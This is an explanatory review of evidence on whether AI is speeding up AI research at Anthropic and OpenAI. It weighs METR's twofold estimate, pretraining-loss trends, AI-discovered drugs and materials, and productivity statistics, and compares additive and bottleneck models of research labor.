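According to the most direct estimate of a change in pace, the AI company Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

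METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate depends somewhat on which models are included. Recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), while including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Lorica also reports that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

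METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. Outsiders can partly check the speed-up against public models, but not METR's estimate of AI's share.

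#### Other explanations for the speed-up

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler account in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing thread. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains to work through problems at length before answering. Nobody credited that change to AI assistance, because coding agents were still weak. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup in 2024 but showed a similar one in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later.

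Epoch AI also links the earlier break to reasoning models. It found that progress accelerated on three of four capability measures around the time these models appeared. The fourth, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

Anthropic credited people with part of the progress in METR's period. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation for the jump in ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. After interviewing the staff involved, the company attributed the gains it could identify to "human research, not AI assistance". This is compatible with METR's 80%, which refers to the acceleration at the end of the period, but it means AI did not cause all of the year's doubling.

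#### How much AI labor a doubling would take

If AI assistance did double the pace, it must have multiplied research labor by much more than two. Cotra (2026) derives this in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

1. Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If algorithms supplied two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
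2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, the speed-up is the square root of the increase in labor, so labor has to rise four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner. After several months of it, the increase in labor may have to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which is close to tenfold, though programmers have misjudged such gains before. A tenfold increase in labor means AI adds the work of nine researchers for every human one. Cotra instead compares the tenfold gain to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes, because a team of ten duplicates some of its work. With a λ of 0.75, matching that gain by hiring would take about 21.5 times as many people.

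Extra computing power could reduce the amount of labor required. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a model in which

software progress = labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research compute stays on its old path, tripling the pace of software progress takes 7.4 times the labor (3^(1/0.55)). If research compute also rises to three times its old path, tripling the labor is enough. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration then falls below 50%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out such a rise in research compute, since experiments are a separate use of chips. AI would still have contributed indirectly if the company bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive.

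### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A second analysis suggests a much larger change. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

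Much of that ratio comes from how slow the earlier period was. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that time, but nearly all of the gain came from later stages of training. The commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of human research at once and used computing power it already had.

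Spreading the gains over those two years gives a more modest figure. From February 2024 to November 2026, loss fell by

2 × 0.022 + 0.75 × 0.156 = 0.161

which is 0.059 a year, or 2.7 times the old rate. By Cotra's square-root rule, AI would need to multiply labor by about 50 to speed up progress 7.1-fold, but only by about seven to speed it up 2.7-fold. The second amount is within the range she estimates for Anthropic. If gw is right, however, ordinary human research and delayed investment could explain the break with no contribution from AI at all.

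Growth in computing power could also explain the faster fall in loss, depending on how quickly its use in pretraining had been growing. Suppose loss falls by about the same amount each time effective compute doubles. For loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, effective compute would have to double 7.1 times as often, which means raising its yearly growth factor to the power of 7.1. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been growing 10-fold a year, it would now have to grow about 13-million-fold a year, which is impossible. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, it would have to grow about 18-fold, which a company catching up after a long pause might manage for a short time.

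Loss is also only a partial measure of progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which Anthropic published its loss curve, notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

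The two measures also differ for 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note on why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two capability indexes did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output. The sevenfold figure is therefore much weaker evidence of faster AI progress than the twofold one. OpenAI's test data are also limited, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement.

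### Drugs and materials

AI has made the early stages of drug development faster, but there is little evidence that it has improved results in patients. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes a drug, now called rentosertib, for a fatal lung disease. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target in the body and to design the molecule, and went from the target to a candidate for testing in about 18 months.

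The clinical trials took much longer. Insilico had its candidate in early 2021, and Xu, Ren and colleagues published the results of a mid-stage trial in 2025, in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. Among 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. This is promising, but the groups were small and the trial was short, so the drug still needed larger trials.

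Success rates show a similar difference between early and late stages. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) found in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety, well above the industry's usual rate. About 40% passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works. That is close to the usual rate, although few molecules had got that far. If the pass rate in the first phase rose from 50% to 85% and nothing else changed, 1.7 times as many drugs would reach the market per candidate tested.

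Drug approvals have not surged. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 50 new drugs in 2021, 37 in 2022, 55 in 2023 and 50 in 2024. These numbers can't show whether AI research labor works, because companies chose nearly all of those molecules years before today's systems existed. If development takes ten years, a molecule that AI designed in 2026 would reach patients around the mid-2030s.

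In materials science, even the number of early discoveries is in dispute. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that a robotic laboratory directed by AI had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two thirds were probably disordered versions of known compounds. Identifying what the robots had made still took careful human analysis.

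### American productivity

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, so there is no sign of acceleration in this measure.

Output per hour is a loose guide to research progress. It rises when companies invest in more equipment, including data centers, and when office workers use AI for ordinary tasks, neither of which requires a new discovery. TFP removes the effect of equipment but still includes the gains from office workers using AI.

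A large speed-up in one small field would also not show up in national statistics. The leading AI companies employ around 10,000 people, or about 0.1% of the world's researchers. If AI made all of them ten times as productive, and their work counted towards TFP like any other research, world research effort would rise by 0.9%. With a λ of 0.75, TFP growth would rise from 1.25% to about 1.26%. Measured American TFP growth fell by 0.7 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, more than 80 times the size of that increase.

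Raising TFP growth by 0.7 percentage points, enough to stand out after a few years, would take about 8 million human-equivalent AI researchers spread across science. Even if AI labor had reached that level in 2026, most of its effect would come later, once companies had put the new knowledge to use.

### Additive or bottleneck?

In the additive model, AI researchers add to human ones, so any field with enough AI labor should speed up. In the bottleneck model, a field speeds up a great deal only if AI can do nearly all of its tasks. The bottleneck model predicts the pattern across fields so far, with large gains in mathematics and little change in finished drugs. But the additive model also fits this pattern if AI companies have so far put most of their research labor into mathematics and their own software, or if the results in other fields are still to come.

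Productivity data provide some evidence against the additive model. By the middle estimate given earlier, AI chips could have done the work of 14 million researchers at the end of 2025. If AI had actually added that much labor across science, with full and immediate effect, TFP growth would have risen from 1.25% to about 2.4%. No increase near that size has appeared. Either the chips were doing other work, or AI could not do enough of the research tasks, or the added labor takes a long time to affect TFP growth.

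AI development offers a closer test because estimates exist for both the extra labor and the extra progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's finding counts against the most extreme bottleneck view, in which more research labor barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. The finding does not test the more moderate view that computing power limits the speed-up to several times today's pace.

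The table shows how much faster algorithms would improve in each model if labor increased while computing power for experiments followed its previous trend. Labor and computing power have equal weight in models where both matter, and λ is 1.

| Model | Labor rises 4-fold | Labor rises 12-fold | Labor rises 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, computing power doesn't matter | 4 | 12 | 100 |
| σ = 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 10 |
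| σ = 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| σ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cotra estimates that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before. A σ of zero doesn't fit that estimate unless something else caused all of the acceleration. If the staff's report of a twelvefold gain is right, a σ between about 0.6 and 0.9 fits best, and the additive model predicts far too large a speedup. If the true gain is only fourfold, a σ of 1 fits. The additive model also fits in that case if λ is 0.75, because duplication reduces its predicted speedup from 4 to 2.8. With more computing power for experiments, a lower σ would fit too.

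METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. The models' predictions differ sharply only at much larger amounts of labor. With a hundredfold increase in labor, algorithms would improve ten times as fast if σ is 1, but less than four times as fast if σ is 0.7.
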